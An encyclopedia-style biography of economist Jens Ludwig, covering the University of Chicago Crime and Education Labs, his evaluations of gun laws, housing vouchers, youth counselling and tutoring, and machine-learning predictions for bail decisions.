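# Jens Ludwig: economist, Crime Lab director and machine-learning researcher

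## Ludwig's education, university posts and research centres

Jens Ludwig, born in 1968, is an economist at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy who studies crime, poverty and education. He directs the university's Crime Lab, co-directs its Education Lab and, since 2026, has led the Bike Shop @UChicago, a centre that builds algorithms for governments to use. His early work mostly asked whether particular laws and programs reduce crime or help poor families. Much of his later work asks how well judges and other officials decide, and whether a computer could help them decide better. For example, a judge choosing whether to jail or release a newly arrested defendant has to predict what that person will do if released. New York City's judges make hundreds of these predictions a day, and the courts keep records of what released defendants did next, so researchers can compare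 the judges' predictions with statistical ones. Such comparisons led Ludwig, a specialist in gun violence, to publish on machine learning.

Ludwig has repeatedly used three research methods. A randomized trial assigns people by chance to a program or a comparison group, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the program. In a natural experiment, a law, rule or accident determines whom a policy affects, rather than the researcher. Machine learning fits a prediction rule to past cases, and researchers judge the rule by how well it predicts cases not used to fit it. Researchers use trials and natural experiments to find out what caused a change, whereas machine learning can predict outcomes accurately without showing why they happen.

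### From Rutgers to Chicago

Ludwig earned a BA in economics, with a minor in religion, from Rutgers College in 1990 and a PhD in economics from Duke University in 1994, according to Ludwig's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025). The dissertation, "Information and inner city educational attainment", influenced Ludwig's later work less than the doctoral adviser did, whom Wikipedia's *Jens Ludwig (economist)* names as Philip J. Cook. Cook and Ludwig surveyed private gun ownership in the United States for a 1997 report, wrote the book *Gun Violence: The Real Costs* (2000) and have continued to publish together.

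Georgetown University hired Ludwig in 1994 to teach public policy. He became an associate professor there in 2001 and stayed until 2007. During those years he was also a visitor at a poverty research centre that Northwestern University and the University of Chicago ran jointly (1997 to 1998) and at the University of Chicago's law school (2004 and 2006). According to his University of Chicago education profile, he began working in 1995 on the evaluation of Moving to Opportunity, a federal experiment that offered families in public housing the chance to move to less disadvantaged neighbourhoods. He directed its long-term evaluation from 2006 to 2020. In 2006 the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management gave him its David N. Kershaw Prize, which honours researchers for contributions made by the age of 40.

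The same year, Ludwig became a part-time, non-resident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. The Milken Institute's 2026 speaker page, *Jens Ludwig*, lists the fellowship as current, but his own CV, which is the better authority, lists it as ending in 2022.

Ludwig moved to Chicago in July 2007. His first chair there was the McCormick Foundation Professorship of Social Service Administration, Law, and Public Policy, according to a biography from the NYU Marron Institute. He held it jointly in the university's policy school, the Harris School, and its school of social work, then called the School of Social Service Administration, according to The Hamilton Project's *Jens Ludwig*. He now holds the Edwin A. and Betty L. Bergman Distinguished Service Professorship at Harris. The CV lists "7/2007-present" beside the Bergman title, but the line beneath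 dates the McCormick chair from 2007 to 2019, so he cannot have held the Bergman chair since his arrival.

### The Crime Lab

Four months after that arrival, early on 19 November 2007, two men tried to take a book bag from Amadou Cisse near campus, and one shot him dead. Cisse, a doctoral student in chemistry, had defended his dissertation a few weeks before. His was one of 443 homicides in Chicago that year, according to the UChicago News article *How Crime Lab uses academic research to impact public policy*. The *Chicago Tribune* had already published the names of 27 public-school students killed during one school year, a count that soon rose to 31. Ludwig has said the university responded with soul-searching, because it had a long record of Nobel prizes but little effect on the streets around it.

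The university could offer research. Ludwig later summarised a 2005 review from the National Academies of Science as finding that researchers knew next to nothing about how to reduce gun violence. He first took the idea of a crime research centre to Harold Pollack, a professor in the School of Social Service Administration who had helped draw him to Chicago by calling the city "a broad canvas". With backing from the dean of Pollack's school and the provost, the two secured seed money ($100,000, according to the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *About Us*).

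Their first hire was Roseanna Ander, a program officer at the Joyce Foundation, who became the founding executive director. Ander already knew the people in Chicago whom the lab would need as partners. In her view, the city had plenty of ideas for preventing violence but no way to tell which of them worked, because each agency and charity held data on only its own part of the problem.

Sources disagree on when the lab began. *The First 10*, a history that Ted Alcorn wrote for the two labs at the end of their first decade, gives 2007. The lab's website, UChicago News and Ludwig's CV all give 2008. The later year is more likely, because a 2007 launch would have left the founders at most six weeks after Cisse's death to raise the money and hire Ander.

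Ander has said that the lab builds its research agenda by asking policymakers which problems they most need to solve, whereas academics more usually start with a puzzle that interests other academics. Data-sharing agreements with agencies and community groups give the lab crime data in close to real time. It has also run design competitions to find programs worth testing, and a charity and a youth agency created Choose to Change in response to one of them. The lab evaluates programs by randomized trial where it can. Its first large trial was of Becoming a Man, a counselling program for teenage boys. The lab sometimes places staff inside agencies, and from 2017 its analysts worked in Chicago police districts.

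The first officials the founders approached were doubtful. Ludwig recalled "blank stares at best and deeply skeptical looks at worst", which he has blamed on the gap between what academic journals reward and what governments can use. The labs' speed seems to have helped. Evelyn Diaz, who ran Chicago's Department of Family and Support Services from 2009 to 2015, told Alcorn that the labs "match the pace of a policymaker". By the mid-2010s the lab had opened a second office, in New York, at the invitation of the mayor's administration. It now has more than 100 staff.

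A researcher who depends on an agency for data has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The University of Chicago Crime Lab also sometimes evaluates programs it helped to create. It says it both designed and evaluated one police training course, Situational Decision-making. The lab commits itself to honest reporting even when the findings are "difficult for key partners or ourselves to hear". That is the right rule, but an outside evaluation is stronger evidence than a promise. Some accounts of the lab's work are not independent either, since UChicago News belongs to the university and *The First 10* is partly a thank-you to partners.

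Philanthropy pays for much of the work. The provost's office and the Joyce, MacArthur and McCormick foundations provided the early grants. MacArthur had given more than $8 million by the end of the first decade. That total included a $1 million award for creative institutions, which the CV and the Council on Criminal Justice's *Jens Ludwig* date to 2014 and UChicago News dates to 2013. The John and Laura Arnold Foundation became a regular supporter in 2013, gave more than $10 million to projects at both labs and helped to launch the New York office. In 2018 Ken Griffin, a university trustee, gave $10 million for work with the Chicago police. The owners of five of the city's professional sports teams have together given $1 million a year since 2017. A group of local donors called the Investors' Council covers day-to-day costs, which are harder to raise money for.

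These sums are small compared with what governments spend on policing and schools, and the founders planned around that. Ander estimates that a million dollars of private money can steer tens of millions of public dollars every year if it goes to promising programs and to finding out whether they work. This depends on officials acting on the evidence, which they have sometimes done in Chicago. The city put tens of millions of dollars into building on Becoming a Man after the lab reported its results.

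### The Education Lab and national roles

Ludwig, Pollack and Ander founded the Education Lab in 2011 with Jonathan Guryan, an economist then at the university's Booth School of Business. It aimed to raise high-school graduation rates, both for their own sake and because the founders thought schooling could reduce violence. It works the same way as the Crime Lab. Conversations with Chicago school leaders suggested that ninth-grade mathematics was the course that most often kept students from graduating, and in 2012 the lab began to test an intensive mathematics tutoring program. A federal child-health institute granted the labs $6 million in 2014 to evaluate education programs, and the drug company AbbVie gave $15 million in 2018. Both labs are now part of the Harris School, along with sister labs for health, poverty, and energy and the environment.

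Ludwig's main affiliation outside Chicago is with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit organisation that circulates American economists' new work before journals publish it. He joined as a faculty research fellow in 2005, later became a research associate, and has co-directed its working group on the economics of crime since 2007. According to the NBER, he and the Harvard law professor Crystal Yang also co-lead a project funded by Arnold Ventures. From 2014 to 2019 he chaired the crime program of the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a research network that promotes randomized trials, and sat on its board.

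In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, elected Ludwig a member. Although he is an economist, he had also published research on health. He was lead author of a 2011 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on how moving neighborhoods affected obesity and diabetes, and he and Cook had been writing about the medical costs of gunshot injuries since the 1990s.

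Some of Ludwig's other posts put him in contact with officials whose decisions he studied. He advised the "Bail Lab" of the New York City mayor's criminal justice office from 2015 to 2021. He served on the transition teams of Cook County's chief prosecutor, Kim Foxx, in 2016 and Illinois governor JB Pritzker in 2018. Since 2021 he has helped run a summer workshop at Chicago on machine learning and economics.

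### The Bike Shop @UChicago

The newest centre began with a $20 million gift from Thomas Dunn, a university trustee, and Susan Dunn. The Harris School of Public Policy announced the gift on 4 February 2026. The centre's name comes from Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, who called computers "bicycles for the mind". *The AI Economist* (Simison, 2025) traces the image to a 1973 chart in *Scientific American* that compared how efficiently different animals move and showed that a human on a bicycle was more efficient than any of them.

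The comparison guides how the Bike Shop designs algorithms. It wants them to do things people cannot, so that officials make better decisions with the tool than they did alone. The usual ambition for AI, according to UChicago News' *$20 million gift launches lab at Harris School*, is an algorithm that can do what people can do. The Harris School calls the Bike Shop's field algorithmic public policy, meaning the combination of human judgment and machine learning in public decisions and services.

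That definition takes in two kinds of tool, and the first four projects divide between them. Two of the projects aim to extend a person's judgment:

- Oeindrila Dube, a Chicago professor, leads work on combining AI with behavioral science to help police officers through the high-stakes decisions of a shift.
- Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), leads an attempt to give teachers a map of what confuses their students.

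The other two use machine learning to make a public service better or cheaper to deliver on a large scale:

- Christopher Berry, also at Chicago, is working on how American cities collect money from their residents, with the aim of making collection fairer and more efficient.
- Amir Jina, Michael Kremer and Pedram Hassanzadeh want to bring AI weather forecasts to farmers and other vulnerable people in developing countries.

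Ludwig leads the centre but none of these four projects.

The concern with scale grew out of trouble at the older labs. In the foreword to *The First 10*, Ludwig described a "series of failures or re-starts" behind the successes, and new difficulties in expanding pilot programs. Expanding a tutoring scheme from a few hundred students to a whole city means finding, training and paying many more tutors, whereas software costs far less to copy. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, the dean of the Harris School, accordingly presented the Bike Shop as an answer to the problem of "getting what works to extend beyond the lab". Whether it will be one is an open question, because agencies still have to adopt the tools and their staff have to use them well. Ludwig has supervised a separate University of Chicago project on using such tools well, *Combining human and machine intelligence for policy impact*, which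 examines what people know that an algorithm does not and when they should overrule its advice.

Mullainathan runs the sister centre, the Bike Shop @MIT. He has worked with Ludwig for many years, including six on the Chicago faculty, and returned in 2024 to MIT, where he holds a joint appointment in economics and in electrical engineering and computer science. The student-confusion project is an example of what the two centres call a bicycle. Simison reported that Mullainathan, his MIT colleague Ashesh Rambachan and collaborators in India are collecting thousands of examples of mathematics homework and plan to use AI to find where each student's reasoning goes wrong. A teacher with a full class can mark every answer and still miss the misunderstanding behind a mistake. The algorithm would identify the misunderstanding so that the teacher could address it.

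The Chicago centre has been hiring since its launch. In April 2026 it advertised for someone to turn its research into working products. The duties listed in the University of Chicago's *Head of Product Strategy & Development* (2026) include pricing, patents, licensing and work with government partners. The centre also sought an executive director, to serve under the academic director, and a machine-learning researcher. The Harris School Bike Shop's *Machine Learning Researcher* notice describes the centre as a computer science and economics lab. The gift funds the researcher's post for one year at a time.

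Ludwig still studies crime as well as algorithms. His *Crime in Covid Times* (2026) came out as an NBER working paper in September. In November, Ludwig, Cook and four co-authors followed it with *Policy Evaluation Beyond Significance Testing* (Chau, Cook and colleagues, 2026). They studied Chicago's contract for ShotSpotter, a system of sensors that detects gunfire, and examined how to evaluate such a policy.

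## Evaluations of gun laws, neighborhoods, youth programs and policing

Ludwig's early evaluations included studies of gun laws. Researchers cannot assign these laws at random, so Ludwig relied on natural experiments, including a federal law on handgun sales that he studied with Cook.

### The Brady Act

From February 1994 the Brady Act required people buying handguns from licensed dealers to wait five days and pass a background check. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia already had equivalent rules, so the act directly changed the law in only 32 states. *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (2000), by Ludwig and Cook, uses death records from the four years before the act and the four years after it to compare the change in homicide and suicide rates in those 32 states with the change elsewhere. This comparison removes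 trends common to both groups, such as the nationwide fall in crime during the 1990s.

This comparison works only if gun homicide rates in the two groups would have followed the same path without the law. Before 1994, the groups' rates moved closely together for adult victims, but the gap in rates for victims under 21 nearly tripled from 1985 to 1993. Ludwig and Cook therefore relied on adult deaths.

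Ludwig and Cook found no detectable effect on homicide. The adult homicide rate fell by 0.34 per 100,000 more in the 32 states than elsewhere, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.58 to a rise of 0.91. Gun suicides among people aged 55 and over fell by 0.92 per 100,000, or about 6 percent. Nearly all of that fall came in the 27 states where the waiting period had lengthened, which suggests that the delay mattered more than the check. Some older people may have used other methods instead, and the fall in their total suicide rate was too small to distinguish from chance. An instant computer check replaced the waiting period in 1998, and they warned that gun suicides among older people might rise as a result.

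The homicide result does not show that background checks fail to prevent murder. Guns sold in the 32 states were often used in crimes in the others. If the act reduced that traffic, homicides would have fallen in both groups of states and the comparison would not have shown the effect. The act also did not cover private sales, which made up about 40 percent of gun transfers and supplied most criminals. Even the direct effect was probably too small to detect. Using an earlier study of Californian buyers, Ludwig and Cook projected that the 44,000 refusals in the 32 states in 1996 would have prevented about eight homicides.

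### The effect of an offer and the effect of taking part

A randomized trial removes doubt about whether two groups were alike at the start, but people can turn down what the researchers offer them.

Suppose a charity picks 1,000 of 2,000 boys by lottery and invites them to a counselling program, which half of them attend. Over the next year, the police make 200 arrests among the boys who weren't invited and 160 among those who were. The invitation has cut arrests by 20 percent. Economists call this the intention-to-treat effect.

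Suppose that 70 of the 160 arrests were of boys who attended and 90 were of boys who stayed away. The program did nothing for the boys who stayed away, so similar boys in the uninvited group should also have had about 90 arrests. That leaves 110 arrests among the uninvited boys who would have attended if asked. The attenders had 70, which is 36 percent fewer. The same 40 fewer arrests are therefore a 20 percent effect of the offer and a 36 percent effect of taking part. Comparing the attenders' 70 arrests with the 90 among boys who stayed away would be a mistake, because boys who turn up for counselling differ from boys who do not.

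A city budgeting for a program needs to know the effect of offering it, because some people will always decline. The effect of taking part is larger and is usually the one in the headlines.

### Moving to Opportunity

The federal housing department enrolled about 4,600 families from public housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York between 1994 and 1998. A lottery gave some of them help finding a home and housing vouchers that they could use only in neighborhoods with poverty rates below 10 percent. Others received ordinary vouchers, and a comparison group received no new voucher. Just under half of the families with the restricted vouchers used them to move.

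The adults who moved did not find more work, although many social scientists had expected them to, but their health improved. Ludwig reported in a 2011 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the offer of a restricted voucher lowered the share of women with extreme obesity by about three percentage points and the share with diabetes by about four. Jeffrey Kling, Ludwig and Lawrence Katz found in 2005 that the police arrested girls in the voucher groups less often, while boys' arrests for property crime eventually rose.

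In 2008 the sociologists Susan Clampet-Lundquist and Douglas Massey argued in the *American Journal of Sociology* that the experiment was a poor test of whether neighbourhoods matter. The vouchers limited where families could move by a neighbourhood's poverty rate but not by its racial makeup, so many moved to places that were less poor but still segregated. Families had to stay for only a year, and many later returned to poorer areas. Clampet-Lundquist and Massey found that adults who had spent more time in better-off and more integrated neighbourhoods were more likely to work and earned more.

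Ludwig and six co-authors replied in the same issue. They pointed out that the lottery determined who received a voucher, but each family chose how long to stay. An adult with a steady job can more easily remain in a better neighbourhood, so the pattern could appear even if the neighbourhood had no effect on earnings. They also maintained that the vouchers had produced large enough differences in where families lived to make the lack of an effect on adult earnings informative.

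The reply was right about method but did not settle whether long exposure to a neighbourhood matters. Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Katz, a co-author of the 2008 reply, later linked the families to tax records and found that it matters a good deal for children. They compared lottery groups within each age band, so the results did not depend on which families chose to stay. Children who were under 13 when their families moved with a restricted voucher earned about 31 percent more in their mid-twenties than similar children in the comparison group. Children who moved as teenagers gained nothing and may have lost a little, and adults again showed no gain in earnings. Clampet-Lundquist and Massey were therefore right to suspect that years in a neighbourhood count, though more for children's future earnings than for the adults they had studied.

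### Becoming a Man

Becoming a Man, a program developed by the Chicago charity Youth Guidance, tries to change how teenage boys react, without the expense and disruption of moving their families. Groups of about eight meet a counsellor for an hour a week during the school day. In one early exercise, a boy has 30 seconds to get a ball from his partner's fist. Almost all the boys use force. The counsellor then asks why nobody just asked for the ball, and the partners usually say they would have handed it over.

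Ludwig and five co-authors reported two trials of the program in *Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2015), which appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2017. The first trial covered 2,740 boys in 18 Chicago schools in 2009–10, and some of them were also offered after-school sports. The second covered 2,064 boys in nine schools and ran for two years from 2013. In each trial, about half of the boys offered the program attended at least once. The reductions in arrests by the end of the program were as follows, with the percentages for the effect of the offer calculated from the published arrest rates.

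| Trial and type of arrest | Effect of the offer | Effect of taking part |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, violent crime | −21% | −45% |
| First trial, all arrests | −11% | −28% |
| Second trial, violent crime | −35% | −50% |
| Second trial, all arrests | −22% | −35% |

The figures for the second trial come from its second year, for which the researchers had about eight months of arrest records. The violent-crime result in that trial was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a loose standard. In the first trial, the researchers could follow the boys for longer, and the effect on violent-crime arrests had disappeared a year later. The gains at school lasted longer, and taking part raised on-time graduation by seven percentage points, from 38 percent, although that estimate was also significant only at the 10 percent level. The program cost less than $2,000 per participant, and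 the researchers valued the crime it prevented in the first trial at 5 to 30 times its cost.

A third trial tested a related program in Cook County's juvenile detention centre. A court-appointed administrator was introducing group sessions on thinking habits, along with other reforms, one living unit at a time when a union lawsuit halted the work halfway. The researchers persuaded staff to assign arriving boys to reformed or unreformed units by lottery. Staff could not always follow the lottery, so assignment to a reformed unit raised a boy's chance of living in one by only about 25 percentage points. Assignment lowered his chance of returning to detention within 18 months by about four points. Living in a reformed unit lowered that chance by an estimated 16 points, from about 80 percent.

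Heller and colleagues think both programs make boys react less automatically. A boy who has learned on the street to resist anyone who pushes him around may also resist a teacher who tells him to sit down. The counsellors teach him to check what kind of situation he is in. They do not tell him never to fight, since in some neighbourhoods he may have to.

To test this, the researchers had boys from the second trial play a game for money in which a classmate seemed to have provoked them, and timed their responses. Program participants retaliated about as much as the others but took longer to decide how to respond. The increase was about 80 percent among the 117 boys who played the simplest version and nearer 40 percent across all four versions, some of which imposed a delay. School surveys gave no sign that the program worked by building persistence or social skills, though fewer than half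 of the boys in the first trial had answered them. Heller and colleagues call their evidence for the theory suggestive, which seems fair.

### Saga tutoring

The Education Lab's best-known trials tested Saga Education's daily mathematics tutoring for Chicago secondary students, with two students to a tutor. Saga kept costs down by hiring tutors without previous teaching careers. *Not Too Late* (Guryan, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) reported two trials in which taking part raised mathematics scores by 0.18 to 0.40 standard deviations. Grades in other subjects also rose, and the gains persisted into later years. In an earlier version, Guryan and colleagues noted that their estimates for high-school graduation were imprecise.

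The Overdeck Family Foundation, which helped to fund Saga, puts the pooled first-year test-score gain at 0.12 standard deviations for students offered the program and 0.28 for those who took part. A gain of 0.28 would move a student in the middle of the class past about one in nine classmates, and a gain of 0.12 past about one in twenty.

These results contradicted a common belief that adolescence is too late to help students who are far behind in math. School districts then faced the problem of finding thousands of tutors.

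### What happened when programs grew

Becoming a Man grew quickly. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Becoming a Man* page lists more than $100 million in new public investment since the first study, and the program has reached Boston, Dallas, Kansas City, Los Angeles and London. The lab ran two more trials in Chicago as the program spread to other schools and students, and the results were less favorable.

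The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018) combined all four trials, which included 9,804 young people. Two seemed to show benefits, one had mixed results and one seemed to show harm. Taking part lowered violent-crime arrests by between 19 and 37 percent, depending on when the researchers measured them, and only the larger figure was statistically significant. Estimated benefits fell to between 2 and 10 times the cost. In the expansion trial, only 31 percent of the boys offered the program ever attended, compared with about half in the other trials. The researchers tested the obvious explanations for the uneven results, but none fit the data well.

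On its web page, the lab reports that the two later trials found no statistically significant effect and does not mention that one pointed towards harm. It also calls the research "enormously promising evidence" that such programs can dramatically reduce gun violence. But the trials measured arrests for violent crime, which can fall without a drop in shootings.

In *Scope Challenges to Social Impact* (Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues, 2021), Ludwig and three colleagues examine why successful programs so seldom transform a social problem. They distinguish a program's scale, the number of people it reaches, from its scope, the share of each person's relevant decisions that it affects. They use school lunches as an example. Moving fruit to the front of a cafeteria has enormous scale because it costs almost nothing and works in any school, and it raises the healthy share of what children eat there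 from 33 to 36 percent. But it has very little scope. If children eat a quarter of their meals at school, the healthy share of their overall diet rises by less than one percentage point.

Becoming a Man has the opposite difficulty. Boys can use the habit of pausing in any confrontation, but teaching it takes a skilled counsellor. Such counsellors are scarce, and as far as Bhatt and colleagues knew, their pay had not risen much as the program expanded. Much of the work also depends on each counsellor's judgment, so Youth Guidance could not simply give new staff written instructions to follow. The program's estimated effect shrank as more boys across Chicago took part, but the researchers treated this as only suggestive because the trials were too small to rule out a constant effect.

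One remedy is to test, before a program expands, what its larger staff could achieve. In *The Economics of Scale-Up*, Davis, Guryan and colleagues (2017) proposed staffing a small trial with a random selection of the people a much larger program would have to hire, instead of the best few applicants.

Saga tried using fewer tutors. In a later version, each tutor takes four students, teaching two while the other two work on a computer. Social Programs That Work (2024) puts the cost of this version at $2,600 per student. A 2024 trial by Monica Bhatt, Guryan and others found that it raised mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, close to the original's results. This is more encouraging evidence about expanding a program than any from Becoming a Man, probably because software can replace half of a mathematics lesson more easily than half of a counselling session.

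Choose to Change, a program that emerged from one of the Crime Lab's design competitions, combines intensive mentoring with group therapy for young people at higher risk. Early results suggested that it cut violent-crime arrests by about half. Newer results are more modest. Abdul-Razzak, Domash and colleagues (2025), in *Longer-term Impacts of a Youth Behavioral Science Intervention*, found that being offered the program lowered the chance of any arrest over two years by 18 percent but left the total number of arrests unchanged. The two results measure different outcomes, so the second does not refute the first. The newer finding suggests that the program kept some young people out of trouble without reducing the police's overall workload.

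### The police data centre in Englewood

In early 2017 the Chicago police, with the Crime Lab's help, opened a Strategic Decision Support Center in Englewood, a South Side district with many shootings. Officers and civilian analysts there watched camera feeds, gunshot sensors and crime forecasts in one room and used them to direct patrols. The lab estimated that the center cut shootings in the district by 26 percent in 2017, relative to what would have happened without it. This is the lab's best-known policing estimate, and it was made without random assignment.

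This estimate deserves less confidence than those from the early trials of Becoming a Man. It covers one district in one year, whereas the trials compared thousands of boys. The city also chose Englewood because violence there was severe, after Chicago's homicides had reached their highest level in about two decades the year before. Shootings often fall after such a peak whatever the police do. Comparing Englewood with other districts can correct for part of this, but only if shootings in Englewood would otherwise have changed as they did in those districts. New equipment, extra attention from commanders and changes in patrols also began at the same time, so even if they reduced shootings, it would be unclear which of them was responsible.

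The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published its own evaluation of the centres in 2019. It also found that they were associated with less crime, though the results varied by district and type of offence and were mostly smaller than the lab's figure for Englewood. RAND had no part in founding the centres, so its findings make it plausible that they did some good. But RAND could not assign the centres at random either, so the 26 percent remains an estimate for the most favourable case.

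The lab's ties to the police matter here because an evaluator without a lottery has to make far more small choices about comparison districts and dates. Readers have to trust that the wish for a good result did not influence those choices.

### Unforgiving Places

Ludwig's book *Unforgiving Places*, published in April 2025, brings this research together in a general account of gun violence. In an interview with the Hoover Institution that month, Ludwig said that the remedies people favour depend on their politics, with some wanting more prisons and police and others wanting more spending on schools or drug treatment. According to the book, the first group thinks shooters are bad people whom only punishment will deter, and the second thinks poverty has driven them to crime. Both views assume that a shooter has weighed the costs and benefits.

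Ludwig thinks most shootings are arguments that got out of hand while somebody had a gun. The psychology is the same as in Becoming a Man. People rely on fast, automatic judgments, and their mistakes are most disastrous where guns are common and nobody steps in. In *Guns + Violence*, a commentary on Ludwig's book, the economist Sethi sums up its practical advice as treating guns and violence as two problems. The United States has more guns than people and is unlikely to give them up, but governments can still do something about the violence.

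The book therefore suggests both programs like Becoming a Man and changes to places. Cleaning and planting vacant lots is one of the better-tested changes. In a randomized trial in Philadelphia, it reduced gun violence by 29 percent in the poorest neighbourhoods. Improved lots can draw more people outdoors, where they might interrupt a quarrel.

The central idea, which Levy called "stunningly simple" in *Rethinking Gun Violence*, may be too simple. Two members of rival groups who lose their tempers over an insult may also be continuing a months-long feud, and counting the shootings that began as arguments will not separate the two causes. The trials are also weak evidence for so broad a claim. Boys in the first Becoming a Man trial were no less likely to be arrested for violence a year after the sessions ended, and the later trials were disappointing.

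Recent evidence from Baltimore is also awkward for the book. The city expanded focused deterrence, in which officials warn members of violent groups that further shootings will bring a concentrated police response, and also offer help to those who want to stop. Kapustin, Chalfin and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* that the city's homicide rate during the study period was about 25 percent below that of a comparison built from other large cities. Such warnings can work only on people who think about consequences at least some of the time. The offer of help may account for part of the effect, and a warning can also give a young man an excuse to walk away from a fight. Still, the result suggests that incentives matter more than an account centred on split-second decisions implies.

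Ludwig still makes this argument, and presented it to a committee of the Illinois House in April 2026, according to the University of Chicago Crime Lab. He has been careful about claiming credit for the 29 percent fall in Chicago's homicides in 2025. In a February 2026 opinion article, which the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) summarised, Ludwig and Katie Hill wrote that nobody knew exactly why homicides fell, and that national trends were a likelier cause than anything particular to Chicago. They warned that the gains were fragile and that the city should not cut its public-safety budget in response.

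The experts interviewed for Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why Are Homicides Declining Across the United States* (2026) also could not pinpoint which approaches were working where. In the first quarter of 2026, homicides were down 38 percent from a year earlier in Philadelphia, 27 percent in New York and 44 percent in Washington. With violence falling that fast in several cities at once, a program in any of them will look successful unless its evaluators have a good comparison group.

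## Predicting outcomes to improve bail and other public decisions

Ludwig took up machine learning with Mullainathan. The two had published an article with Jeffrey Kling in 2011 on the design of policy experiments. Mullainathan turned to machine learning in 2012, after finishing a book on scarcity, and told Simison that he "woke up on a Tuesday morning with nothing to do". He wanted a subject far from what other economists were studying, and AI was then "on no one's list".

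Ludwig traces his thinking to a conversation in a car, which he describes in his talk *Man vs Machine Learning*. He asked a friend, a medical school professor, about the biggest mistake of the friend's life. The friend recalled a patient with chest pain whose blood test pointed to a heart attack. But he found the man calmly eating watermelon and kept him out of intensive care. Half an hour later the man went into cardiac arrest. Ludwig concluded that vivid but irrelevant details easily mislead people, and thought of judges deciding whom to jail before trial.

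Ludwig's background in evaluation mattered to his later work on prediction. He said that free software makes it fairly easy to build a prediction algorithm, but that finding out whether the algorithm would improve decisions is "a difficult social science problem".

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Ludwig and Mullainathan worked out the general idea with Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Ziad Obermeyer, then at Harvard Medical School. In *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), they compare two imaginary policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to invest in a rain dance, so she needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. He needs to know only how likely rain is, because his umbrella will not change the weather. A prediction policy problem is a public decision like the umbrella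 one, in which the best choice depends on a forecast.

The distinction comes from a short formula. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff. A change in the decision affects the payoff in two ways:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct value of the decision. An umbrella is useful only when it rains, so working out this term requires predicting Y. The second term is how much the decision changes the outcome, multiplied by how much the outcome matters, and estimating it requires causal evidence. The second term is zero for the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain, and the first is zero for the rain dance if we ignore the cost of the dancers.

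Economists' standard tools suit the second term better. Ordinary regression avoids systematic error in the weight it gives each factor, which can make its predictions worse. Suppose it estimates one factor's weight as 1, give or take 0.001, and another's as 4, give or take 10. The second estimate is mostly noise, so shrinking it towards zero would improve the forecast. Machine learning methods do this routinely, and researchers choose how much to shrink the weights by testing which setting best predicts cases they have held back. Researchers can then no longer read the weights as measures of cause and effect.

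Kleinberg and colleagues tried the approach on hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who dies within the year. They used claims records for 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010 to predict who would die between one and twelve months afterwards. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them, which would have made the question causal rather than predictive.

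Overall, 4.2 percent of patients died in that period, but among the 1 percent with the highest predicted risk, 43.5 percent did. If Medicare had given the riskiest tenth of operations to eligible patients at moderate risk instead, it would have avoided about 10,500 futile operations a year, but it would also have postponed surgery for about 38,500 people who would have lived to benefit from it. Even with a good forecast, a policymaker has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

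### The bail study

A judge's choice between jailing and releasing a defendant before trial resembles the umbrella problem. The judge knows that a jailed defendant cannot skip court, and is uncertain only about what the defendant would do if released.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 bail decisions about people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2018. Judges released about 74 percent of the defendants, and 15 percent of those released later missed a court date. New York law required judges to consider only that risk, so the researchers trained their algorithm to predict it. They call a missed court date a "crime" for convenience, so the study's best-known result, a 25 percent cut in crime, is a cut in missed court dates. Ludwig does not mention this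 in his talk.

The algorithm used each defendant's age, current charge and past record, including earlier missed court dates. It did not use race or information about what happened in the courtroom. The researchers tested it on defendants whose records they had not used to build it. For the 1 percent it ranked riskiest, it predicted a 62.6 percent chance of a missed court date. Judges released almost half of these people, and 56.3 percent of those released missed court.

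To evaluate the algorithm across all defendants, the researchers had to address a problem they call selective labels, in which earlier decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed. If the algorithm would release a defendant whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether he would have returned to court. The problem doesn't arise when the algorithm would jail a defendant whom the judge released, because the researchers know whether he returned to court and that jail would have prevented him from missing it.

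They took advantage of this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. An invented example shows how the comparison works:

- A lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 135 miss court.
- A stricter judge hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 800 defendants, of whom 112 miss court.
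- The researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and use the algorithm to pick the riskiest 100 for jail. If 45 of those 100 had missed court, the remaining 800 account for 90 missed dates.

The algorithm and the stricter judge each left 800 people free, but the algorithm's group missed court 22 fewer times. The researchers knew how each person had behaved because the lenient judge had released all 900.

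Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants and had 18.7 percent fewer missed court dates. They drew these extra detainees from the whole range of predicted risk. If they had jailed the same number of extra people in order of predicted risk, starting with the highest, they could have cut missed court dates by 32.9 percent. They could also have achieved the same 18.7 percent reduction by jailing only 6.3 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient judges did.

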